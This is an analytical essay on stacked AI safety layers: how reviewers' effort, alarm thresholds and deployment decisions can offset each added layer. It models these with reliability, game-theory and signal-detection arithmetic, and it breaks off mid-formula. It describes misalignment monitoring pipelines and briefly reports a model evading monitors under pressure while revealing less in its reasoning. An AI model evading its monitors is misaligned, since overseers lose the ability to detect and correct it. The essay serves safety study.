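# Risk compensation and diffused responsibility across stacked AI safety layers

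## How AI safety layers are stacked, and how one layer can weaken another

Defence in depth means guarding against a serious accident with several safety measures, or layers, so that the accident happens only if all of them fail. Nuclear engineers rely on it, and so do the companies that build the most capable AI models. These companies want to stop people from using a model to do harm, such as by breaking into computer systems, and to stop models from doing harm that nobody asked for. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that has collected candidate layers for AI, includes background checks on staff as well as software. The usual picture is the "Swiss cheese model" of the psychologist James Reason, in which every layer is a slice with holes and an accident gets through only where the holes line up.

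Adding a safety layer may change how people behave. Risk compensation means taking more risk, or less care, because a protective measure has made an activity seem safer. Diffusion of responsibility means that each person feels less duty to act when others could act too. Both matter for AI because the people who build, tune and watch each layer in a developer's stack know that the other layers exist.

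### The layers and the people who run them

A safety layer is one measure that can by itself prevent or catch a dangerous outcome. *AI Safety Part I*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Stamos, orders the work as a written specification of how the model should behave, then safety training, adversarial testing, safeguards at deployment, and live monitoring. In practice the order is looser. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, starts with containment while a model is still in research, then adds alignment tests and close monitoring once staff begin to use it, and protection against misuse once the public does.

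Research teams carry out safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and to stay within the limits its operator has set. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), on the model GPT-6 Astra, calls alignment (making a model behave as its developer intends) the "primary lever" against misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests on OpenAI's own collection of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's training), while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. The layer's miss rate, meaning the share of dangerous cases reaching it that it fails to stop, therefore fell from 41 to 8.5 per cent on that test.

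The next layer is testing before a model goes into wider use. Evaluation staff and outside experts look for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and other people then decide what the results mean. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires a written justification for accepting the remaining risk. *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison on a discussion forum, reports that Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer and takes high-risk cases to its board. Unlike the other layers, such as classifiers that block single requests, this one can stop the release of a whole model.

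A safeguards or trust-and-safety team usually maintains the runtime classifiers, which are automatic detectors that run while people use the model. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a set of these classifiers, each a version of Claude that monitors the conversation for a particular kind of violation. Security and infrastructure engineers handle containment by running the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what the model can reach if it misbehaves. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets the aim that compromising one component should not be enough to open a way to the internet.

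Human review of alerts comes last. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) numbers four automated stages before it, from 0 to 3. Light detectors called activation probes read patterns in the model's internal activity, a second AI model reviews what the probes flag, and an investigating agent reconstructs the case. On sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network records. These stages work as a chain, so they form one safety layer with several parts, although OpenAI calls them layers. A case reaches a person only if the earlier stages pass it along, so even a careful reviewer cannot catch what the probes missed. If each of the four stages passed along nine in ten true cases, about 66 in 100 would reach a person, and adding a stage would lower that figure.

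To counter this, OpenAI tunes the probes to flag generously, accepting more false alarms, and forwards a random 5 per cent of the traffic that the probes let through. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports both measures, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* (2026) also reports the second. The generous tuning makes sense only because later stages filter the flagged traffic. One check can therefore allow another to be more sensitive, so the interaction between checks need not be harmful.

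### The independence product

Take a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes software largely on its own, and suppose attackers try 1,000 times to make it plant a hole in a company's login page. Safety training fails to stop 100 of the attempts. A classifier misses 10 of those 100. An engineer who must approve every change misses 1 of the remaining 10. Each layer misses one case in ten, and together they miss one in a thousand:

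0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

The independence product is the product of all the layers' standalone miss rates. A layer's standalone miss rate is its miss rate when there is no other layer to rely on. The product is a valid estimate of the combined miss rate only if the layers do not affect one another and do not tend to fail on the same cases.

The chance that every layer fails can shrink quickly as layers are added. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, calculate that ten techniques that each fail one time in ten will all fail together once in ten billion if their failures are independent. If they always fail on the same occasions, the chance that all ten fail is still one in ten, and nine of the techniques add nothing. The benefit of adding layers therefore depends on how independent their failures are, but people who recommend layers seldom state what they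 assume about this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

*CivicShield* (2026) proposes seven safety layers for government chatbots. For an attacker who escalates gradually over a conversation and meets four of them, it multiplies bypass probabilities estimated from the literature to get a 0.045 per cent chance of bypassing all four. It calls this figure an idealised best case and then corrects for layers that analyse meaning in similar ways. The correction covers technical similarities between layers, but not whether a city employee who reviews the chatbot's flagged conversations would read them as closely with six other layers in place as with none. Answering that would require an in-place miss rate, measured while the other layers are running and the people operating the layer know they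 are.

*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that the forum's members evaluate safety measures both individually and in combination, because combined tests can reveal weaknesses in parts that work well alone. A combined test captures human behaviour only if reviewers work as they normally would, and they probably don't when they know a red team is attacking that week.

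### How people undo the multiplication

The simplest way one layer can weaken another is by leading people to put in less effort. A moderator who reads conversations that a classifier has already screened might find nothing wrong for weeks and start reading only the last few lines of each. This is automation complacency, which means monitoring an automatic system less closely because it usually works. Social loafing is a similar effect among colleagues, who put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. Two engineers who must both approve a change may each read it less carefully than a sole approver would. Success in the earlier layers could make this worse. OpenAI writes in *Path to Astra* that it wants future models to be so well aligned that its misalignment monitors never trigger. If it succeeds, the people on call will see only false alarms. *An Overview of Catastrophic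 AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) warns of alarm fatigue, in which frequent warnings make people less responsive to them.

A checker can also work as hard as ever but raise the alarm threshold, which is the strength of evidence it requires before stopping or escalating a case. For example, an analyst on night duty might see an agent trying passwords on a file server. She would wake somebody if the model were untested, but this one passed its alignment evaluation last week, so she decides that it is probably a clumsy search for a settings file and closes the ticket. Her reasoning is partly sound, since a pass is evidence of safety. But her layer exists to catch the cases the evaluation got wrong, and in those cases the pass misleads her.

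Published safety documents contain the same kind of inference. OpenAI's *Safety overview* reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers pushed it to, and that its written reasoning gave away less than its predecessor's. It presents this bad result for one layer alongside a good result for another, that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. OpenAI adds that it takes the trend seriously. Weighing the two findings together is reasonable, but it is hard to tell from outside whether doing so also makes people slower to act on a weak monitor. A fixed rule can keep the threshold for action low. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity after a top-priority alert unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

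Stacked layers can also diffuse responsibility, which typically leaves a check undone rather than done badly. OpenAI sends those alerts to its safety, security and research teams at once. That guards against one person missing an alert, but each engineer who receives it may assume that another has opened the transcript. Similarly, a security team may leave a training cluster lightly guarded because monitoring covers it, while the monitoring team skips the cluster because it is sandboxed. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not running on the evaluations in which its 2026 Hugging Face incident began. That gap alone does not prove diffusion, because OpenAI says it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it ranked as most dangerous, and a deliberate ranking can leave the same gap. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which considers software that AI models write, defend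 and attack in turn, predicts a slower version in which human experts drift from taking part in the loop to overseeing it and then out of it altogether, leaving a "responsibility gap".

The remaining route is an increase in exposure, with every miss rate unchanged. Exposure is the amount of dangerous opportunity a system faces, which depends on how capable the model is, how widely people use it and what permissions it has. For example, a firm whose AI assistant can read email might add a classifier, feel safer, and then let the assistant make payments. If the classifier cuts the combined miss rate to a tenth and the firm then allows ten times as many dangerous opportunities, as many attacks succeed as before. Risk compensation in the strict sense often takes this form, and tests of the layers will not detect it. The Frontier Model Forum presents the trade as a benefit of layering, saying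 that models with stronger behavioural alignment "might need fewer access restrictions". The trade may well be worthwhile, since looser restrictions allow more useful work, but a planner who makes it cannot also count the full safety gain. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a fictional company whose executives answer each warning by saying that the existing protections work well enough, and approve a more capable model each time.

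### Presence effect, failure dependence and shared weakness

The engineer in the coding example can fail in two ways, which need different measurements. In the first, she skims because she knows a classifier has screened every change. Her miss rate rises from one in ten to three in ten on all dangerous changes, including those the classifier would have caught. We call this the presence effect, meaning the change in one layer's miss rate caused by the existence of another layer, whether or not that other layer fails. Her miss rate is higher even on days when the classifier works, though on those days her skimming does no damage and nobody notices it.

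Now suppose she reads as carefully as ever and misses one dangerous change in ten overall. Suppose also that the changes that get past the classifier are the well-disguised ones, and that she misses half of those. This is failure dependence, where a layer has a higher miss rate on the cases an earlier layer missed. The results below use invented numbers and assume that safety training still stops nine attempts in ten.

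| What happens to the engineer | She misses, of all dangerous changes | She misses, of changes the classifier missed | Attacks that succeed, per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 |
| Presence effect only | 3 in 10 | 3 in 10 | 3 |
| Failure dependence only | 1 in 10 | 5 in 10 | 5 |
| Both | 3 in 10 | 7 in 10 | 7 |

An auditor would discover the presence effect by randomly slipping known bad changes into the engineer's queue and comparing her results with those of an engineer who works without a classifier. The same audit would miss failure dependence, which appears only on changes that fool the classifier.

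Layers can also share a technical weakness. If the classifier and an AI code reviewer derive from the same model, one trick may fool both, regardless of how people behave. Shared weaknesses are one cause of failure dependence, and the difficulty of the attacks is another. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier measurement of a seven-layer defence against jailbreaks, in which failures were correlated in all fifteen measurable pairs of layers, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.75 (0 means no association). Almost all of the association disappeared once the researchers sorted the attacks by difficulty, because hard attacks beat most layers. Human behaviour can also make layers fail together. If the engineer trusts the green tick beside each change that the classifier has passed, she will fail on the same changes that the classifier wrongly passed.

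Dung and Mai examine seven alignment techniques for shared failure modes, and the first on their list is organisational rather than algorithmic: a developer's unwillingness to make the sacrifices safety requires. The technical and human causes therefore overlap in practice, but they need different remedies. Building the classifier from a different model won't stop an engineer from skimming because a classifier exists, and a more diligent engineer may still be unable to spot what a well-disguised change hides.

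Adding a layer can still improve safety even if people become less careful. Without the classifier, 10 of the 1,000 attacks in the example would succeed, since training would let 100 through and a careful engineer would miss a tenth of them. With the classifier and an engineer who skims, 3 succeed. Multiplying the layers' miss rates had predicted 1, so the classifier achieves seven-ninths of its expected gain. The offset, the fraction of a measure's expected safety gain that changed behaviour cancels, is two-ninths. Even if the engineer approved everything unread, the total would only return to 10. But if the classifier missed 3 cases in 10, an engineer who stopped reading would let 30 attacks through, three times as many as before it was installed. Greater exposure could also push the total above its starting point. The example doesn't show how large these effects are among real people,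 under what conditions they occur, or whether they cancel the gain from an added layer or only reduce it.

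## Formal models of effort, shared duty and alarm thresholds

If a new layer makes a reviewer less careful, she may cancel the layer's gain or only reduce it, depending mostly on how much her results suffer when she eases off. Formal models make that relationship exact. They can't show how real people behave, but they show that reviewers, companies and on-call engineers could all weaken a stack of layers without anybody being lazy or confused. In most of the models below, people know the risks and do what is best given the time, effort and money involved. The figures for reviewers, filters and alerts are illustrations chosen for easy arithmetic, not measurements.

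### A reviewer who chooses how hard to look

Take the engineer who approves code changes. A share p of all changes is bad. An earlier layer, such as a classifier, misses a share m₁ of the bad ones, and the engineer misses a share m₂ of those that reach her. Each bad change that gets past both costs L. Effort, e, lowers her miss rate, but each unit of it costs c in time and tedium. Her expected cost per change is

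p·m₁·L·m₂(e) + c·e

The first term is the damage she should expect, and the second is her work. The formula assumes that changes the classifier missed are no harder to spot than others. It therefore leaves out failure dependence, so any change in m₂ is a presence effect.

She should add effort until one more unit would save less damage than it costs. Suppose that each unit removes the same proportion of her remaining misses, so that m₂ = exp(−e). After one unit she misses 37 per cent of bad changes, and after two units 14 per cent. Her cost is lowest where p·m₁·L·exp(−e) = c, which gives

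m₂ = c / (p·m₁·L), and therefore m₁·m₂ = c / (p·L)

The joint miss rate no longer depends on the classifier's miss rate. Suppose pL/c is 100. Working alone (m₁ = 1), the reviewer misses 1 per cent of bad changes. Behind a classifier that misses 20 per cent, she lets her own miss rate rise to 5 per cent, so the joint rate is still 1 per cent. The independence product, which assumes she still misses 1 per cent, would have been 0.2 per cent. Her reduced effort fully offsets the classifier's benefit unless the classifier alone misses less than 1 per cent. In that case she has no reason to look at all, and the joint rate equals the classifier's.

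The classifier is still useful. The reviewer's effort falls from 4.6 units to 3.0, so the company gets the same safety for about a third less work. If L and c include everything that matters to anyone, this is the best available result. Problems arise when a planner counts a safety gain as well as the saved work, or when the loss the reviewer feels is smaller than the harm to the public.

The complete offset depends on the shape of the effort curve. If instead m₂ = 1/(1 + e), her cost is lowest where m₂ = √(c / (p·m₁·L)). With pL/c at 100 again, she misses 10 per cent alone and 20 per cent behind a classifier that misses 25 per cent. The joint rate falls from 10 to 5 per cent, whereas independence would give 2.5 per cent, so a third of the expected gain is lost. She stops easing off sooner on this curve because each further unit of effort she drops raises her misses by a larger proportion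 than the last. The joint rate falls with the square root of m₁, so a classifier has to stop 99 in 100 bad changes to cut the joint rate to a tenth of what it is when she reviews alone.

The drop in effort can also outweigh the protection a new layer adds, because many checks are all or nothing. Suppose the engineer can either approve a change untested or first run it in a test environment, which catches nine bad changes in ten and takes effort equivalent to 30 units of damage. With no protection, the expected damage is 100. When there is no classifier she runs the test, because 10 in damage plus 30 in effort is better than 100. A classifier that misses three bad changes in ten cuts the expected damage to 30 without the test. Running the test as well would bring her total to 3 + 30 = 33, so she skips it, and the joint miss rate rises from 10 to 30 per cent. An engineer who stops testing because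 of a mediocre classifier therefore need not be negligent, since her total of damage and effort has fallen from 40 to 30.

Suppose two reviewers know about each other, and both have the exponential curve and costs of the first example. Each would miss 1 per cent alone, so the independence product is 0.01 per cent. But each stops adding effort once the joint miss rate reaches 1 per cent, and any division of the work that achieves that rate is stable. Both may miss 10 per cent, or one may do all the work while the other reviews nothing. If one reviewer cares more about failures than the other, she ends up doing all the work.

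Hausken (2002), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Game Theory*, brought this kind of reasoning into reliability engineering. He treats reliability as a public good, which everyone benefits from no matter who provides it, and finds that the interests of the people in charge of each part generally conflict with what is best for the whole. According to *Effect of disclosing the relation between effort and unit reliability*, which reports a later experiment on his models, he compared workers whose units are connected in parallel with workers whose units are in series. Safety layers are in parallel, since an accident happens only if all of them fail.

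The automated stages that lead to OpenAI's human reviewers are in series, so good work at one stage makes work at the others more valuable, the opposite of the incentive across separate layers. If the other stages forward half of the true cases, an engineer who raises her stage's rate by ten percentage points gets five more of every hundred true cases to the reviewers. If the others forward nearly everything, she gets nearly ten more. Telling staff that their colleagues' checks are excellent could therefore discourage effort across layers but encourage it within one.

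### Drivers, developers and exposure

Managers of an AI company can respond to an added safety layer by releasing a more capable model or giving it more permissions, whereas a reviewer can only work less hard. Economists have studied the managers' kind of response mainly in drivers. LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, a chapter of an open textbook, sets out the theory that Sam Peltzman of the University of Chicago published in 1975. In it, drivers trade safety against what Peltzman called "driving intensity", which covers speed, thrills and saved time. Engineers who forecast the benefit of a seat belt assume that people will drive the same way, but Peltzman argued that a belt encourages intensity because each extra mile per hour now carries less risk of death. In Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman summarizes the paper as arguing that seat belts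 encourage more reckless driving because they make a crash less likely to hurt the driver. He estimated from American roads that riskier driving offset virtually all of the safety gain, a conclusion that *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977) contests.

LibreTexts presents a simple model of the theory in which the risk of an accident equals driving intensity divided by the quality of the car's safety features. The driver wants both intensity and survival, and so maximises (1 − risk) × intensity. With safety features at 1, the best choice is an intensity of 0.5, which gives a risk of 50 per cent. This is far above any real risk, to make the graph easy to read. If the safety features double, an engineer who assumes that intensity stays at 0.5 predicts that risk will halve to 25 per cent. But the driver doubles intensity to 1, so the risk stays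 at 50 per cent.

Driving intensity now adds less risk than before, which encourages the driver to choose more of it and so take on more risk. He is also better off overall, as if his income had risen, and would like to use some of that gain to be safer. The two effects on risk cancel exactly under these particular preferences, but would not under others. LibreTexts states that only data can settle how much drivers offset.

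The economist Philip Trammell has applied the same logic to a company that decides how boldly to deploy AI. People outside the company do an amount S of safety work. The company sees S and then chooses C, which stands for how capable its system is and how widely people use it. Trammell leaves out the company's own safety work to isolate the effect on C. Otherwise, the company could also respond to outside work by doing less of its own, as the reviewer does in the effort model.

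In his model the system either causes a catastrophe, which has a utility of 0, or proves safe, which has a utility of C + k. The constant k is the value of life without the AI, measured against the catastrophe. The chance of survival falls with C and, for any given C, rises with S. Setting it at exp(−C/S) reproduces the results that Trammell states, and the company then maximises

(C + k)·exp(−C/S)

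The maximum is at C + k = S, so the company chooses C = S − k, or deploys nothing if S is smaller than k. When it deploys, the chance of survival is exp(k/S − 1).

| Safety work S | k = 1: C chosen, survival | k = 0: C chosen, survival | k = −1: C chosen, survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 100% | 1, 37% | 2, 14% |
| 2 | 1, 61% | 2, 37% | 3, 22% |
| 4 | 3, 47% | 4, 37% | 5, 29% |

When k is 0, the company's managers consider life without AI as bad as the catastrophe. If the safety work doubles, they double C, which leaves the risk unchanged. This problem has the same form as the driver's, except that it uses a curve instead of a straight line.

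k is usually positive, since most people prefer life without a new AI system to a catastrophe. With little safety work, a company with a positive k deploys nothing and everybody survives. More safety work makes a launch worthwhile. The company then considers itself better off because it gets the benefits of C, but the chance of survival falls, even if the safety work was meant to raise it. Trammell compares this with aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anybody would fly and far fewer people would die in crashes. Safety work raises the chance of survival only when k is negative, meaning that managers think life without AI is worse than the catastrophe. Even then the chance never reaches 37 per cent, because these managers take such large risks at the start.

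All of this assumes that more capability is always worth having. Suppose instead that k is 1 and the company has no use for C above 1. Raising S from 1 to 2 still cuts survival from 100 to 61 per cent, because it prompts the launch. But the company has no reason to increase C any further, so survival rises again to 78 per cent when S is 4 and 90 per cent when S is 10. Trammell thinks that flying has followed this U-shaped path. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work greatly reduced crashes per flight, since passengers would gain little from more reckless flying. He expects racing drivers to compensate more than pilots do, because a little more speed often wins the race.

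Trammell guesses that compensation is usually partial, in part because people take time to respond. He expects it to exceed the safety gain when two conditions hold: life without deployment is better than the catastrophe, and safety worries are keeping deployment well below what the company would otherwise choose. One critic objected that AI companies were hardly holding back at all, so a new safety measure would not lead them to deploy more. Trammell largely agreed about the companies of the time, but thought there was a good chance this would change as systems became more dangerous. An outsider could partly check the second condition. If managers have delayed a model or restricted its permissions on safety grounds, a new layer could lead them to release the model or lift the restrictions. If they would have launched anyway, the layer's safety gain is less likely to be offset. Trammell's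 model also supports safety work on systems that a company will deploy in any case, and firm limits on C.

### The climb to Armageddon

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, reach a bleaker conclusion with less mathematics. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. Chalk won't prevent the fall but will help her get higher first, so a friend who wants her to live should refuse. Their argument about AI, which they call a climb to Armageddon, has four premises:

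- A safety failure is certain to happen. They suggest counting as a failure any event directly responsible for 10,000 deaths or more.
- The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the world to be.
- Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
- People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues' argument implies that people should not provide AI safety measures, but they present this as a puzzle about which premise to give up. They exempt ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because a clean scalpel does not become more dangerous over time.

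In Trammell's model the catastrophe is equally bad whatever the company deploys, and the company's response to safety work changes its probability. Here, by contrast, the failure is certain and safety work changes its size. If AI becomes more powerful each year regardless of safety work, postponing the first failure makes it worse even without risk compensation. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that changed behaviour adds to the harm, because AI that seems safe will attract more funding and so become dangerous sooner.

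Cappelen and colleagues sort the possible replies into optimism, holism and mitigation. An optimist rejects the first premise and hopes that safety can improve faster than danger grows. They answer that every safety measure depends at some point on fallible people or devices, and that near-perfect safety requires increasingly fine control, while causing damage requires none. Even if protective and destructive abilities grew at the same pace, a brief imbalance could cause disaster. These are good reasons to doubt that safety will ever be perfect, but that doubt is not enough to support the conclusion. Suppose that the chance of a first failure is 10 per cent a year, that the damage equals the number of years that have passed, and that a safety measure halves the chance. If the danger never ends, the first failure comes on average in year 20 instead of year 10 and does twice the damage. If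 the danger ends after 20 years, the safety measure slightly reduces the expected damage from a first failure, from 6.4 to 5.7.

Holists accept that the first failure will be worse but want to count everything that follows from each choice. They may hope that people will learn from a serious failure, or that the benefits of AI outweigh the harm. Cappelen and colleagues answer the point about learning by saying that their reasoning applies to each climb in turn. I don't think repeating the argument makes it sound. If the world recovers from each failure in the example and the yearly chances stay the same, the expected total damage over 20 years falls from 21 to 10.5, because there are half as many failures. Cappelen and colleagues describe a similar case, in which somebody can save a village from an attacker who will go on to destroy a town and a city whatever happens. Saving the village makes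 the first successful attack bigger and is obviously right. They concede that AI might resemble this case in some respects and that the net effect of safety measures would then be complicated.

Mitigators want to soften the fall, as a net under the cliff would. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that anybody could do this reliably enough, and they add that mitigation may delay a failure until AI is more powerful. But they allow that handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea, since they make a fall less likely and also give the climber something to grab on the way down. Containment seems closer to a handle than to chalk, because a sandbox can both stop an agent from reaching the internet and limit the damage if it misbehaves. In *AI Safety*, a LessWrong thread about the paper, a commenter raised the separate objection that the main measure some safety advocates want is a pause. A pause keeps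 the climber where she is, so the third premise does not hold for it.

### When anyone could act

Suppose an urgent alert goes to several engineers at once. One of them has to get up and stop the agent, but it doesn't matter which. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) analysed such games and linked them to diffusion of responsibility, which the psychologists Darley and Latané had described in 1968.

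Each of N engineers gains U if anybody acts, and whoever acts pays a cost K that is smaller than U. An engineer who acts is sure of U − K. If she waits, she gets U unless all the others wait too. Let q be the chance that any one engineer waits. Waiting is then worth U·(1 − q^(N−1)). If everybody would certainly act, she would do better to wait, and if everybody would certainly wait, she would do better to act. When all of them follow the same strategy, the only stable point is where acting and waiting are worth the same:

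q^(N−1) = K/U, so the chance that nobody acts is q^N = (K/U)^(N/(N−1))

Let acting cost a tenth of the benefit. A lone engineer always acts, because nobody else will.

| Engineers who receive the alert | Chance that a given engineer waits | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.056 |

As the group grows, the chance that nobody acts approaches 0.1, the ratio of cost to benefit. Each engineer's expected payoff stays at U − K, the same as if she always acted.

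Alerting only one engineer works best on these figures, but that engineer may be asleep. If each engineer is unreachable 5 per cent of the time, an alert sent to one engineer fails 5 per cent of the time. With two or more recipients, the failure rates in the table do not change, because each engineer bases their decision on the overall chance that the others do nothing, for whatever reason, and those who are awake adjust until that chance is back at K/U. Alerting two engineers is therefore best, with a failure rate of 1 per cent. Three is worse than two but better than one, and five is slightly worse than one. When OpenAI sends its top-priority alerts to the safety, security and research teams together, the second team may add a good deal of protection and the third may take some of it away.

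Diekmann's game assumes that the engineers choose at the same moment, without seeing what the others do, and that nobody owns the alert. If either assumption fails, the result can disappear. If the engineers can see on a shared screen that nobody has opened the case, those who waited can reconsider, although they may lose valuable minutes. If a rota makes one engineer responsible, the game has another stable outcome, in which she always acts because she knows the rest always wait. In some later versions of the game, the burden on each volunteer shrinks quickly as more people step forward, and a larger group can then be more likely to act if the burden is low enough.

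### Where to set the alarm threshold

In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone agrees that the alert is real. More often, a checker must decide whether to act on weak evidence, and an earlier layer changes that decision even if she examines each case as carefully as before.

Suppose that she gives each case a suspicion score. Harmless cases score 0 on average and bad cases score d′, and both kinds vary around their averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The number d′ is her discriminability, or how well she can tell the two kinds apart. She stops every case that scores above a threshold t. Let p be the share of bad cases, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. If Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve below z, her expected cost per case is

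p·M·Φ(t − d′) + (1 − p)·F·(1 − Φ(t))

Raising t a little swaps some false alarms for some misses. At the best threshold the two changes cost the same, so p·M·φ(t − d′) = (1 − p)·F·φ(t), where φ is the height of the bell curve. Taking logarithms gives

t = d′/2 + (1/d′)·ln[(1 − p)·F / (p·M)]

The rarer the bad cases, the higher the threshold. Let d′ be 2, let 1 per cent of cases be bad, and let a miss cost as much as 100 false alarms. The best threshold is then about 1.0, and she misses 16 per cent of bad cases. Now put a filter in front of her that removes 90 per cent of the bad cases and none of the harmless ones. Only about one case in a thousand that reaches her is bad. The best threshold rises to about 2.1, and she misses 56 per cent of the bad cases she sees. For 100,000 original cases, 1,000 of them bad, the results are:

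| Arrangement | Checker's miss rate | Bad cases that get through | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker alone | 16% | 157 | 15,800 |
| Filter added, old threshold | 16% | 16 | 15,800 |
| Filter added, new best threshold | 56% | 56 | 1,600 |

The checker is right to raise her threshold. Doing so lets 40 more bad cases through, which is as harmful as 4,000 false alarms, but it prevents about 14,200 false alarms. The filter is still worth having, because the joint miss rate falls from 16 per cent to 5.6 per cent. It would be wrong to multiply the filter's 10 per cent miss rate by the checker's standalone 16 per cent and report 1.6 per cent. That calculation counts the filter's effect twice, because the filter's removal of nine in ten bad cases is also the checker's reason for demanding stronger evidence.

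An analyst who closes a ticket because the model passed its alignment evaluation last week is doing the same thing as this checker. Whether she is right depends on how harmful missed cases and false alarms are, which she may know better than anyone else. But a planner who relies on both the evaluation and her closing few real cases needs to know her miss rate when the evaluation is in place. Otherwise the planner has to tell her to judge each ticket as if the evaluation had not happened, and accept the extra false alarms.

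The checker's best threshold depends heavily on which cases the filter sends on. In the example, she sees the cases that the filter has passed as harmless, as a code reviewer does when a classifier blocks some changes and lets the rest through. The best threshold there is a lax one. Many monitoring systems send on the suspicious cases instead, and the same calculation then gives a strict threshold. If a filter forwards 90 per cent of bad cases and only 5 per cent of harmless ones, bad cases are much more common among those she sees, and her best threshold falls to about −0.5. At that threshold she misses fewer than 1 per cent of the bad cases that reach her, but she cannot catch the 10 per cent that the filter never forwards.

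The derivation assumes that the cases the filter misses are no harder to recognise than others. If they are the well-disguised ones, with a d′ of 1, and the checker knows this, she misses 96 per cent of them at her best threshold. She would miss about half of them at her original threshold, so both the better disguise and the higher threshold contribute to the misses.

### What would break the models

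A fixed procedure removes the choice that these results depend on. If the engineer has to run the same tests on every change whether or not a classifier exists, and does so, her miss rate stays at 1 per cent and the joint rate in the first example is 0.2 per cent. A limit on what a company may deploy likewise removes the choice of C in Trammell's model. But the incentive remains, because somebody still has to deal with the 14,200 false alarms that a higher threshold would have avoided, and will probably want to raise it.

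Professional norms can work too, but their effect depends on what they demand. An engineer who is ashamed of letting any bad change through behaves as if L were larger. Multiplying L by ten in the exponential model cuts the joint rate from 1 to 0.1 per cent, but adding a classifier that misses 20 per cent still does not change that rate. By contrast, a norm about the work itself, such as reading every line before approving, does not weaken as bad changes become rarer. In the volunteer's dilemma, one engineer who acts whatever the others do brings the failure rate to zero.

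Mistaken beliefs can make the offset much larger than these calculations suggest. If the engineer believes the classifier misses 2 per cent when it really misses 20, then on the exponential curve she lets her own miss rate rise to 50 per cent, and the joint rate becomes 10 per cent, ten times what it would be with no classifier. If the checker with the suspicion scores thinks her filter removes 99 per cent of bad cases when it removes 90, she misses 90 per cent of what reaches her. In Trammell's model with k at 0, a company that overestimates the safety work by a factor of two lowers the chance of survival from 37 to 14 per cent. People who underrate their other layers err in the safer direction. But people have little reason to complain about a layer that looks better than it is, so an overestimate may last until something gets through.

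Reviewers may also not choose how much effort they make. If their attention drifts simply because bad cases are rare, as experiments on rare targets suggest, then raising the stakes will not bring it back, and a reviewer could become less careful even when she would be better off looking harder. If reviewing time is fixed, however, adding a filter can make reviewers more accurate. An engineer might spend the same total time on reviews every day and miss 10 per cent of bad changes. If a reliable filter removes half the changes she used to read, harmless ones included, she has twice as long for each of the rest, and on the exponential curve her miss rate falls to 1 per cent. This works only if the filter reduces her workload, and a classifier that blocks only the few bad changes would leave her queue almost as long as before.

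## Organisational theories of redundancy, and a simulation that tested one

An engineer reviewing a code change decides how carefully to read it, but the organisation decides how many other people will review it and what to attempt afterwards. Organisational theorists also study the organisation's decisions. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the American government to put more guards on nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned that this could make the sites less secure. Redundancy means having more than one component that can do a job, in case one fails. Sagan argued that it can backfire through common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

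### More guards, less security

A common-mode error is a single fault that disables every component. In a 2007 conference paper, *How a System Backfires*, Navid Ghaffarzadegan retells Sagan's example of an aircraft. Extra engines make a total loss of power less likely, but each one could also catch fire and destroy the whole plane. At a nuclear site, the equivalent of the fire is a guard who secretly works for the attackers, and every new recruit might be one. This is not risk compensation, because it can happen even if the honest guards stay as careful as ever.

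Social shirking, the diffusion of responsibility among guards who watch the same fence, depends on how the honest guards behave. Each looks less often because the others are there, and none of them can see the others easing off, so each relies on the others to watch more carefully than they do. Ambiguous signs make this worse. A guard who hears a noise and sees that nobody else has reacted may conclude that nothing is wrong, while his colleagues conclude the same from his lack of reaction. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

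Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that shirking contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. Somebody had apparently installed its switches upside down, and more than 100 people had reviewed the craft without noticing. Norman thinks fewer reviewers would have been more likely to catch the error. The crash alone can't show that, because nobody knows what a smaller group would have found, and all the reviewers may have relied on the same faulty drawings.

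Sagan illustrated shirking with assumed numbers, which Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, sets out in a reply. A lone guard is 75 per cent effective. Each guard who joins takes 15 percentage points off everybody's effectiveness, so two guards are 60 per cent effective each, and six are useless. If e is the chance that one guard stops an attack, the chance that at least one of n guards stops it is

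1 − (1 − e)^n

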